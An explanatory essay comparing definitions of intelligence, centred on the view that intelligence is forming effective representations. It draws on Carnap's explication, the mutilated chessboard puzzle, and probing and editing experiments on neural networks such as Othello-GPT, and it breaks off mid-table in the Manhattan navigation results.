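# Intelligence as the ability to form effective representations of the environment, and rival definitions of general intelligence

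## What a definition of intelligence is for and how to judge one

Intelligence is the ability, or set of abilities, that people mean when they call a person, an animal or a machine good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have measured it in humans since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful test. Biologists look for it in other species, and the field of artificial intelligence (AI) is named for the attempt to build it. None of these fields has a generally accepted definition of it.

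Under one family of definitions, a system is intelligent to the degree that it forms effective representations of its environment, meaning internal representations that make its problems easier to solve. Rival definitions are based on accurate prediction, success at reaching goals, learning a lot from little experience, or matching the human range of abilities.

The choice of definition starts to matter when someone wants to compare intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks for a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing when comparing two people, two machines, or a person and a machine. Without one, Chen complains, everybody measures intelligence in their own way, and newspapers report a machine's score on a human exam as if it meant the same as a human's score.

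### How far the experts disagree

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which fourteen leading investigators gave their views on what intelligence is. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts. According to Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities*, the 1921 answers tended to emphasise the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. One 1921 contributor proposed "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact".

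In the later volume's opening chapter, *A Framework for Understanding Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1986) counts two dozen definitions from two dozen authors and sorts them using a framework of fifty-five categories. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that some contributors started from the nervous system and others from mental processes or from motives and goals, while Anne Anastasi placed intelligence in behaviour rather than in the individual. Urbina and Dillon suspect that the experts had moved further apart in the intervening sixty-five years.

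The largest collection comes from two AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list about seventy: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from people working on AI. Four of them show the spread:

- Edwin Boring, a psychologist: intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.
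- Lewis Terman, a psychologist: "The ability to carry on abstract thinking."
- Roger Schank, an AI researcher: "Intelligence means getting better over time."
- John McCarthy, an AI researcher: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

A seventy-year-old mathematician whose skill peaked decades ago has plenty of intelligence by Terman's definition. She has none by Schank's, because she has stopped getting better, and Boring's gives no answer until she takes a test.

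Legg and Hutter are nevertheless optimistic. Many of the definitions, they argue, make the same claim in different words, and the recurring elements are an agent that interacts with an environment, success with respect to some goal, and the ability to adapt to different goals and environments. They combine these into a definition of their own, under which an agent's intelligence is its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (The mathematical version of this definition is called universal intelligence.)

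Another reader, however, can find a different common core. In *What Is Intelligence and What Are the Big Questions about It?*, Sternberg compares three influential definitions from psychology and concludes that all three describe someone who learns new concepts, makes judgments with them and applies them to problems. Concepts and judgments are inside a mind, whereas Legg and Hutter's summary mentions nothing inside the agent. The agreement that each finds is real, but it does not settle whether a definition of intelligence should include what is inside the system.

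### Agents, representations and world models

Suppose a visitor walks out of a railway station and wants to reach a hospital across a river. The visitor is an *agent*, a system that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it can affect and observe, here the streets, the traffic and the people who might give directions. The *goal* is what the agent is trying to bring about, in this case being at the hospital door. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far, such as "Go left at the church, then straight on until the bridge".

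The visitor may also believe that the bridge is at the end of Mill Street. This belief is a *representation*, meaning an internal state that carries information about something, is used by the system because it carries that information, and can be wrong. The visitor uses the belief to decide where to walk, and if the bridge is at the end of Castle Street instead, the belief is false. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but they are not representations for the tree because the tree does not use them. *Intelligent Behaviour* (Coelho Mollo, 2022) gives much the same account and mentions a stricter usage, in which a state counts as a representation only if its meaning comes from the system's own history and workings. A satnav's stored map would arguably fail this condition because its meaning comes from the engineers who loaded it.

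A *world model* is a set of representations from which a system can work out what would follow from different events or actions. Unlike someone with only the list of turns, a visitor who knows how the streets connect can work out before setting off that a closed bridge would mean a detour by the canal path, and roughly how long it would take.

Two visitors can therefore make the same walk by different means, one from a memorised list and the other from a mental map, and an observer will see no difference. A *behavioural definition* depends only on what a system does, so it can separate the two visitors only if they would act differently in some situation, such as when roadworks close the bridge. An *internal definition* requires something of the processes inside the system, so it can separate the visitors even if they never act differently. Much of the dispute over intelligence is about whether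 such an internal difference should count.

### Definitions, tests and causes

People can easily confuse a definition of intelligence with a test for it or a theory of what produces it. The psychologist Hans Eysenck distinguished the three by letter. In the wording Legg and Hutter collected, Intelligence A is the biological basis of mental ability, Intelligence B is how that basis, along with other influences, shows in real-life behaviour, and Intelligence C is performance on tests.

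In 1923, Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko, in *Applied Intelligence*, call a definition *operational* if it defines a thing by how people measure it. Boring's definition appeals partly because, as Urbina and Dillon point out, psychologists had a working test before they had thought much about the concept. Sternberg and Kaufman dismiss the definition as empty and circular. That is a little harsh, because in the passages Chen quotes, Boring offers test scores as a starting point until "further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

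Still, there is a good reason to go beyond Boring's starting point. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly 5 to 25 points per generation through the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), and many scholars doubt that intelligence itself rose so much. Whether or not they are right, their doubt makes sense only if intelligence differs from the score. The distinction also matters for machines. Chen notes that researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and that a model's training data may contain material close to the test it later takes. In either case a high score is weak evidence of ability at anything else, and nobody could state that worry if "intelligence" simply meant the score.

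The claim that intelligent systems form effective representations of their environment can be a definition or a hypothesis about causes. As a definition, it implies that a system without such representations is not intelligent, however well it performs. To test it as a hypothesis, researchers first identify intelligent systems by their behaviour, then look inside them to see whether representations explain that behaviour. Coelho Mollo takes this second approach and keeps the two steps strictly separate. Experiments on brains and neural networks can support or undermine the hypothesis, but they cannot by themselves show that the definition is correct, because a definition is partly a decision about how to use a word, which needs a different kind of defence.

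### Carnap's method

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out such a defence in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where the troublesome word was "probability". He called the method *explication*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing the task as transforming a more or less inexact concept (the *explicandum*) into an exact one (the *explicatum*). Carnap thought we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than the alternatives. He thought it made little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong, because the old concept is vague.

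His standard example is "fish". In everyday speech the word once covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, that excludes whales, dolphins and seals. Many general truths hold for this narrower class, but few hold for everything that swims in the sea, since whales, for example, breathe air and suckle their young. Biology benefited from the new concept even though it contradicts the old usage in some clear cases.

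Chen applies Carnap's four criteria to definitions of intelligence and credits the AI researcher Pei Wang with doing so first, in 2019.

*Similarity to the explicandum* means that the new concept can replace the old one in most cases where people used it. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time a subject needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to what people meant by the word.

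*Exactness* means that the rules for using the concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts, as physicists did when they tied temperature to the motion of molecules. Chen adds a condition for comparisons between humans and machines: the key words must mean the same thing for both. "Memory" may fail this condition, since one can buy more of it for a computer but not for a person.

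*Fruitfulness* means that the concept helps people formulate many general statements, either empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems. Carnap observed that concepts tend to become more fruitful as they move from sorting ("warm") to comparing ("warmer than") to measuring ("25 degrees"). But measurable concepts aren't always fruitful. He mentions psychological quantities that researchers defined exactly with tests and later dropped because they didn't find the laws they expected.

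*Simplicity* comes last, and for Carnap it mainly decides between candidates that do about equally well on the rest.

These criteria can conflict. Speed at solving a thousand equations would be an exact and simple measure, but a poor match for the ordinary idea of intelligence. Chen also interprets fruitfulness too narrowly, by asking whether researchers can afford to test for the property and whether test results carry over to real situations. These are good questions to ask about a test, but Carnap's wording also allows a definition that supports theorems even if nobody can run it as a test. At least one serious candidate is of that kind.

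The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once stated precisely. For intelligence, the reply seems partly right. If someone asks how intelligent a machine is because she wants to know whether it can run a hospital pharmacy unsupervised, an exact concept that bears on this answers her question. Strawson's objection holds if the concept has no bearing on it.

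Explication also doesn't guarantee a single best definition. Carnap concluded that people who argued about "probability" had been talking about two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the frequency of an event in the long run, and that no wider concept covered both. The *Methodology* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap notes that one concept can have several explications for different purposes, and that none of them is the "correct" one. Chen, who wants one universal definition, is assuming that "intelligence" will not turn out to cover separate concepts the way "probability" did.

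### Five further requirements

Carnap's criteria apply to any concept. Coelho Mollo proposes five requirements specifically for a concept of intelligence, aiming to find one that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share.

1. Species-neutrality: the notion should not favour one species in advance, as it would if language or chess were the entry ticket.
2. Origin-neutrality: it should not favour systems that evolved over systems that somebody designed, or the reverse.
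3. Multiple realisability: it should not favour one kind of mechanism in advance, since quite different mechanisms may produce intelligence.
4. Epistemic distinctiveness: it should do explanatory work that neighbouring notions such as cognition and rationality do not already do.
5. Responsiveness to scientific practice: it should refine the way scientists already use the word without overturning it.

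The last of these is close to Carnap's similarity, with scientists' usage in place of everyday usage, and distinctiveness is one part of fruitfulness. The neutrality requirements add something new to Carnap's criteria, but they are less neutral between the rival definitions than they look. Coelho Mollo holds that, together with multiple realisability, they invite a purely behavioural account, which he goes on to give. A defender of an internal definition can answer that representations may be made of neurons, silicon or any other suitable material, so requiring them favours no material or species. This answer covers differences in physical structure, but not the more abstract possibility that systems organised in quite different ways, some without representations, might all behave intelligently. Coelho Mollo allows that later findings could overturn multiple realisability, for example if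 one functional organisation turned out to be both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. He objects only to assuming this at the outset.

### Seven hard cases

Awkward examples are the usual way to put pressure on a definition. How much one of them counts depends on what the definition is for. Carnap asked for agreement with ordinary use in most cases, so a single odd result is not fatal. Coelho Mollo gives little weight to the giant lookup table, which the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981, on the ground that the laws of nature rule out building one. That is fair if the aim is a working tool for scientists, and less fair if the aim is to state what intelligence consists in. These seven cases divide the main definitions most sharply:

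- A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature by switching the heating on and off.
- A bacterium swims towards food by comparing the concentration around it now with the concentration a moment ago.
- A chess program beats every human player and can do nothing except play chess.
- A giant lookup table holds a sensible response to every possible input and finds the right one by brute search.
- A paralysed person thinks clearly but cannot move or speak.
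- A person given a fortune can reach many goals that were out of reach yesterday, with no change in how she thinks.
- A language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change goes on answering new questions, but no conversation alters those weights.

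## Intelligence as forming effective representations of the environment

Under the representation-based definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can form effective representations of its environment. This wording doesn't seem to come from any single author. It summarizes a claim that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have made in several versions.

"To the degree" makes intelligence a matter of more or less, so we don't have to classify a thermostat as either intelligent or unintelligent. It can have almost no intelligence. "Can form" means that intelligence depends on making representations. A satnav gets little credit for its road map, since it could not produce one for a city that its makers had left out. "Environment" has to include problems on paper as well as streets and weather, or the definition would not cover mathematicians. "Effective" can mean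 at least four things.

### Four readings of "effective"

- Accurate: what the representation implies about the environment is true, or nearly true.
- Compact: the representation takes little memory to store and little work to use.
- Useful for the task at hand: actions chosen with its help succeed at what the system is doing now.
- Reusable: it goes on helping when the task changes.

The map of the London Underground shows how these can conflict. A printed map is outside the passenger's head, so it is not a representation in the sense used here, but the trade-offs are the same and easier to see. *Mind the Map!* (Guo, 2010) reports a test in which the map captured only about four per cent of the variation in the real spatial relationships. For example, it shows the north–south lines between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate as running east–west.

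So the map is inaccurate about distance and direction but accurate about which lines meet where. It is also compact, and very useful to someone deciding which train to catch and where to change. The distortion helps with both, because, as Guo points out, a map drawn to scale would be hard to read and unwieldy to carry.

The London Underground map can be a poor guide to which of two routes is quicker. Guo analysed route choices using data that London Underground had collected between 1998 and 2005. Passengers often took a route that looked shorter on the map but was longer, and even the most experienced trusted the map over their own journeys. In the published version, *Mind the map!*, a one per cent increase in a route's length on the map affected choices about twice as much as a one per cent increase in its travel time. Guo modelled ordinary journeys and didn't give different maps to different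 passengers, so something else about the routes that looked long may explain part of the effect. Still, the most likely explanation is that people used a representation made for one task on a related task, where it misled them.

Psychologists who study planning have proposed a way to trade off two of the readings. Their theory, *value-guided construal*, is that people search for a good representation of a task as well as for good actions. According to TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, a representation is good in this theory if it is simple and planning with it leads to success. In symbols, the value of a representation $r$ is

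$$V(r) = U(\pi_r) - C(r)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy that the person works out from $r$, $U$ is how well that policy does in the real task, and $C$ is the cost of the representation's complexity. Accuracy has no term of its own. An error matters only if it spoils the plan, so a false belief that never changes a decision costs nothing. Reusability is missing too, because $U$ covers a single task.

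### The mutilated chessboard

The standard example of a good representation comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from an ordinary chessboard leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining board exactly.

The obvious approach is to start laying dominoes. If you go along the rows from the top left and always cover the first empty square, the squares to its left and above it are already full or missing, so the domino must point right or down. With at most two choices for each domino, there are at most $2^{31}$ sequences, or about two billion. A computer can check that many, but a person can't, and will only come to suspect that the last two squares are never side by side. On a 20 by 20 board the same limit is $2^{199}$, or about $8 \times 10^{59}$,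 and trying placements is hopeless even for a computer.

We can now colour the squares by numbering the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and calling a square black if its row and column add up to an even number, and white otherwise. The missing corners are at (1,1) and (8,8), with sums of 2 and 16, so both were black. A full board has 32 squares of each colour, which leaves 30 black and 32 white. A domino always covers two adjacent squares, whose sums differ by 1, so it covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones, so no arrangement can cover this board.

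Colouring the board adds no information, since anyone who knows a square's row and column can work out its colour. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations *informationally equivalent* if everything in one can be inferred from the other, and vice versa. They call them *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. The plain and coloured boards are informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent.

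John McCarthy's *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964) posed the puzzle as a challenge for computers. It states the problem in formal logic, using rows, columns and the direction each domino points, but not the colours of the squares. The statement was easy to write, but McCarthy could not see how to turn the counting argument into guidance for the standard proof methods, and he predicted that the problem would be very difficult for programs.

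He was right for a long time. Theorists later proved that resolution, the method of inference behind many automatic solvers, requires proofs of this result that grow exponentially with the size of the board. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) confirms that the puzzle is still hard for Kissat, a conventional solver, and finds that proofs become compact once the method can also reason about remainders after division by 3. Division by 3 works where division by 2 would not because the mismatch between the colours is 32 − 30 = 2, which is divisible by 2 but not by 3.

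The impossibility can also be proved without colours. In a note added later to *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), McCarthy recalls that Shmuel Winograd offered such a proof and called it "non-creative", which set off a contest to find the least creative proof. Winograd's argument goes row by row. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of dominoes must also extend into the third, and the same holds for all seven gaps between rows. Seven odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same reasoning, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd. The total must then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes, which is an odd number.

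Under the representation-based definition, the step that takes intelligence is finding a description of the board, by colours or by odd and even rows, that lets the contradiction be shown in a few lines. The subtraction that follows is simple enough for a child. Someone who looks at a blank board and thinks of dividing its squares into two kinds has nearly solved the problem. A person who learned the trick from a book has the same representation but did not form it.

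That makes solved puzzles hard to use as evidence of intelligence. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* describes an experiment in which chess players solved the checkerboard problem faster than other people, and with less surprise and pleasure. They did no better than anyone else on a puzzle about eight coins, where chess knowledge didn't help. This suggests that the players already had a suitable representation of the checkerboard problem and needed less ability to form one, so their speed is weak evidence of their intelligence.

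The colour count also solves some new problems. It shows that dominoes cannot cover any board that has lost two squares of the same colour. The mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that they can always cover a board that has lost one square of each colour. But the count is not enough if you remove the two white squares next to a black corner and two black squares from elsewhere. The board still has 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner because both its neighbours are gone. Someone who kept only the totals, not the positions, could not tell that the board was impossible to cover.

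### Who holds the view, and how they differ

Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, expected failures of this kind in any model. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) hypothesized that thought works by modelling external events. A bridge designer translates the bridge into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. The prediction resembles what she would have learned by building the bridge and sending a train over it.

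Craik defines a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the water, though it doesn't look like a tide. Models are useful because they are cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing, which is why the designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a small ship in a tank. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. But because a model differs from what it imitates, it is "bound somewhere to break down".

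*The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a philosophical thesis on mental representation, takes from Craik the ideas that mental models share the structure of what they represent, that their main use is prediction, and that the brain's function is regulation. Craik's chapter does not define intelligence. Defining it as the ability to form effective representations adds the requirement that the system form its own models. Kelvin's machine predicts tides well but does not meet this requirement, because Kelvin did the modelling.

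Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, changed his mind about which part of Craik's picture is central. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he made prediction the basis of intelligence. If somebody moved the handle of your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, and Hawkins took this as a sign that the brain is constantly predicting what it will sense next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, with prediction serving mainly to show the brain when its model is wrong. He now proposes that thousands of small columns in the brain's cortex each learn models of objects, using coordinates attached to the object to represent, for example, where on a coffee cup a finger is resting.

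Hawkins's later definition uses the word "learn", and on a strict reading, a language model with fixed weights doesn't meet it. Such a model has finished learning in one ordinary sense and no longer has the ability to learn. Under the wording "can form", the model may still qualify if it builds a new representation of each new problem while it works. Researchers can look for such representations inside the network.

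*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ideas of what learning is. In *pattern recognition*, a system learns which outputs go with which inputs. In *model building*, it learns how the world produces what it observes, and can use that knowledge to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. Lake and colleagues value models above all because they can be reused. In the video game Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A person who has learned the game can immediately play it with a different aim, such as losing as fast as possible or finishing close to a chosen score, but a network that has learned only which moves raise the score has to be retrained. The networks the paper discusses are old by now, but the contrast doesn't depend on them.

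In a 2015 interview, Nautilus' *Ingenious*, the complex systems researcher David Krakauer instead describes intelligence as making hard problems easy. In his example, an ignorant person given a Rubik's Cube turns it at random, a stupid person turns the same face forever and never solves it, and an intelligent person has rules that guarantee a solution within some number of steps. He also applies this description to athletes and to birds, which make flying look effortless.

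The solver in the Rubik's Cube example doesn't need to form a representation, since someone who had memorised the rules from a leaflet would do just as well. Krakauer brings in representation when he discusses genius, which he says makes problems "go away" by changing how people represent them, as Kepler did when he replaced circles upon circles with the ellipse. By these standards, the colouring of the chessboard is closer to genius than to intelligence. Krakauer therefore only partly supports the definition, because his test for intelligence is how easily a system solves the problem, which an observer could in principle judge from outside the system.

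*The Art of Making Problems Simple*, a preprint, comes closest to the definition as stated. It proposes that intelligence arises from the ability to construct and revise "representational normal forms", which are coordinate systems that make prediction, comparison and inference simple. The ability rests on four operations, and the chessboard can illustrate all of them:

1. Identifying lawful generators of variation, meaning the rules that produce the different cases. Every arrangement of dominoes comes from repeating one move, which is to cover a square and a neighbour.
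2. Quotienting task-irrelevant differences, or treating things as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter. All black squares become interchangeable.
3. Constructing measurable axes for ordered reasoning. Here the axis is the number of white squares minus the number of black ones.
4. Selecting representations that "locally flatten" the space of possibilities. On the chessboard, a branching search becomes a single subtraction.

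The preprint also claims that tests such as Raven's matrices (in which people complete a pattern of shapes), analogies and mental rotation predict performance so broadly because each requires people to reorganise a problem into a suitable form. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to come up with after the fact. The evidence would be much stronger if somebody measured the four operations separately from the tests and found that people who were good at the operations also did well on the tests.

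### The argument for the definition

The case for the definition can be set out in five premises:

1. Most problems have far more possibilities than any system can check one at a time.
2. A system that still solves many such problems reliably must be ignoring most of the possibilities without missing the ones that matter.
3. It can do this only if it has a representation from which it can easily work out what matters.
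4. New problems often need new representations, so success over a wide range of problems depends on the ability to form them.
5. The word "intelligence" is best reserved for whatever inside a system explains its success over a wide range of problems.

If all five are true, intelligence is the ability to form effective representations.

Premise 1 is safe to assume. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a post about the planning research described above, points out that even a trip to the grocery store involves nearly infinite possibilities. Premise 2 follows from premise 1 if we leave aside luck and outside help. Premise 4 is reasonable, though a system with a few very general representations would need to form new ones less often.

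Premise 3 is more doubtful. Evolution or training might give a system habits that pick the right action without representing anything, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that much intelligent behaviour works this way. The chessboard puzzle is a milder counterexample. General matching algorithms, which pair each item with a compatible neighbour and improve the pairing step by step, can settle any domino puzzle without any insight about colours, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the board. A defender can reply that the algorithm's designer had already represented the board as a network of neighbouring squares. That is true, but then the program succeeded by using a representation that its designer had formed.

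Premise 3 also omits the processes that use a representation. Larkin and Simon argue that a representation's worth depends on these processes. Physics professors complain that students won't draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon suggest that students who lack rules for drawing inferences from a diagram will find it largely useless. Colouring the chessboard likewise helps little if the person never thinks to count the squares of each colour. So "effective" describes a representation together with the processes that operate on it, and two people with the same mental picture may differ in intelligence because one of them can do more with it. The definition can accommodate this, but only by giving up the idea that intelligence depends on representation alone.

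Premise 5 treats a claim about causes as a definition. Strong legs help to explain fast running, but nobody defines speed as leg strength, since a runner with weaker legs and a better stride may be faster. The defender's best precedent for such a definition is temperature, because the motion of molecules explained so much of what thermometers showed. Whether intelligence is more like temperature or running depends on whether one kind of internal process underlies nearly all wide-ranging success, which nobody can yet assume.

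The hard cases do give premise 5 some intuitive support. Someone who inherits a fortune can suddenly achieve far more, but her representations are no better, so the definition correctly makes her no more intelligent. A paralysed person who thinks clearly keeps all of his intelligence. The giant lookup table has none, or almost none, because whoever filled it in did the thinking. People who judge intelligence purely by behaviour will reject that last conclusion.

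### Effective for what?

The main conceptual objection is that "effective" always means effective for some purpose. If so, the word makes the definition depend on goals, and the definition may amount to Legg and Hutter's with an extra clause about how the agent achieves its goals.

The objection is strong. Colouring the chessboard is very helpful if you want to cover it with dominoes, but useless if you want to know how much varnish to buy. For varnish, the best representation is the number of squares, 62. Without a purpose, there is no fact about which representation is better. The view's supporters concede this in their own wording. Craik says that a model works like the real process "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", which depends on what someone is considering. *The Art of Making Problems Simple* has people discard differences that are irrelevant to the task. In value-guided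 construal, the task is part of the formula.

Judging a representation by its accuracy still requires a purpose, because there are endlessly many facts about a chessboard, including the position of every scratch, and something has to determine which ones matter. Compactness alone is a worse standard, because the most compact representation is an empty one. Requiring both accuracy and compactness is more promising, and leads to theories that define intelligence as compressing and predicting observations. These theories still depend on a purpose, since they make prediction the goal and somebody has to choose which observations are worth predicting.

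The usual reply is that a representation can be judged over many possible purposes, whether or not the system has any of them. Hawkins makes this point with a map. A general can use it to plan an attack and a merchant can use the same map to plan a trading journey, and neither aim is in the map. To write the reply as a formula, let $U_t(\pi_{r,t})$ be how well the system would do at task $t$ if it planned with representation $r$, and let $w_t$ be the weight given to that task. Then

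$$V(r) = \sum_t w_t \, U_t(\pi_{r,t}) - C(r)$$

This extends the criterion from usefulness for one task to reusability across many. It also suggests an experiment in which a system explores an environment with no assigned task and is then given tasks it could not have foreseen, as Lake and colleagues imagine doing with Frostbite. A system with a good general representation would adapt quickly, as the visitor outside the railway station could if she knew the streets and was asked to find the post office instead of the hospital.

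The reply shows that an intelligent system need not want anything. Someone else judges its representations by how well they serve a purpose, and a system indifferent to every purpose could still score very well. This definition therefore differs from any view on which intelligence consists in pursuing goals.

It still depends on purposes, though, because we have to choose the weights $w_t$. If we weight all purposes equally, we can't tell good representations from bad ones. Suppose you sort the 62 squares into two non-empty groups, and the purposes are all the yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this square in such-and-such a set?" There are $2^{62}$ of these, one for every set of squares. If you know only which group a square belongs to, you can be sure of answering exactly four of them: the questions about the first group, the second group, the whole board and the empty set. This is true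 however you sort the squares, so sorting by colour, which solves the puzzle, scores no better than sorting at random.

So some purposes must count for more than others. The extra weight could go to the purposes people have, but that would favour humans in advance and break the requirement of species-neutrality. It could also go to simpler purposes, or to those that tend to arise in a world with regularities like ours. Each of these choices is defensible, and Legg and Hutter have to make a very similar one when they decide how much each environment should count towards an agent's score.

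The objection therefore rules out defining intelligence without mentioning purposes. But the definition still differs from its rival when two systems succeed equally well and only one of them forms representations.

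## How researchers test what a neural network represents

To rank two equally successful systems by the representation-based definition, researchers must find out what each one represents without relying on its success. This is very hard with a brain. It is easier with an artificial neural network, because researchers can record every number the network computes, change some of them and run it again.

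Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. Most of the networks below are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a game, and predicts the next one.

### Reading a board from a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. To work out the legal moves, you need to know the current colours of the discs, some of which may have flipped several times.

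Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The lists gave only the squares where players had put discs, with no rules and no picture of a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain this accuracy, because the error rate on unseen sequences was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

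To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given property from a network's activations. The method has four steps:

1. Run many games through the finished network and save its activations after each move, together with the true board at that point.
2. Train the probe to predict from the activations alone whether each square is black, white or empty. The network itself does not change.
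3. Test the probe on activations that it has not seen.
4. Repeat everything with a network whose weights are random.

The last step is necessary because even a random network passes on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might compute the board from that information. Li and colleagues first tried a linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights. It got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong on the trained networks, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on a random network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the network trained on random games, but still got about 25 per cent wrong on the random network.

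Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was not linear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same weights and found a linear representation. It tested whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether the disc is black or white. The first linear probe did badly largely because it tested for black or white. A disc is black when it belongs to the current player and it is black's turn, or when neither is true. If the activations encode those two conditions, no weighted sum of them can express that rule.

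Researchers later found similar results in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. They also report that the models learned very similar board features.

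A successful probe shows that the network contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. Information that the network doesn't use isn't a representation. In the same way, the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but they don't represent it because the tree doesn't use that information.

### Editing the board

To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations and watched the predictions. They stopped the network partway through its computation and chose one square, which the probe might read as white. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the square as black, using the rule

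$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $p(x)$ is the board that the probe reads from it, $B'$ is the board with the one square changed, $L$ measures how far apart those two boards are, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers also receive information from earlier moves and could otherwise restore the old disc.

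If the network uses this information to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the edited board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the edited boards. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and there the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because those boards could not have appeared in training.

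Editing therefore gives much better evidence of a representation than probing alone, but it has limits. An edit may change more than the researcher intended, because the probe shows only that the decoded board has changed. And in this experiment, a successful edit shows that the network uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, but not whether it would use that representation for anything else.

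### Two routes to the same corner

Researchers can also test for a representation without looking at activations. If you reach a street corner by two different routes, the streets you can take next are the same. A system that represents where it is should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into two tests. In the first, they take two routes that end at the same corner, let the network continue one of them, and check whether it also allows each continuation after the other. In the second, they take two routes that end in different places and check whether the network allows the continuations that are valid only after the first route, and rules them out after the second. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above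 1 per cent.

Checking only whether the next move is legal would be much simpler, but it can be badly misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board. Only a long sequence of moves would expose it, because it would eventually choose a full column.

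Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points of journeys from New York taxi records but computed the routes themselves instead of using the drivers' routes. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. To test how well the networks recovered from detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one.

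| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the location | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
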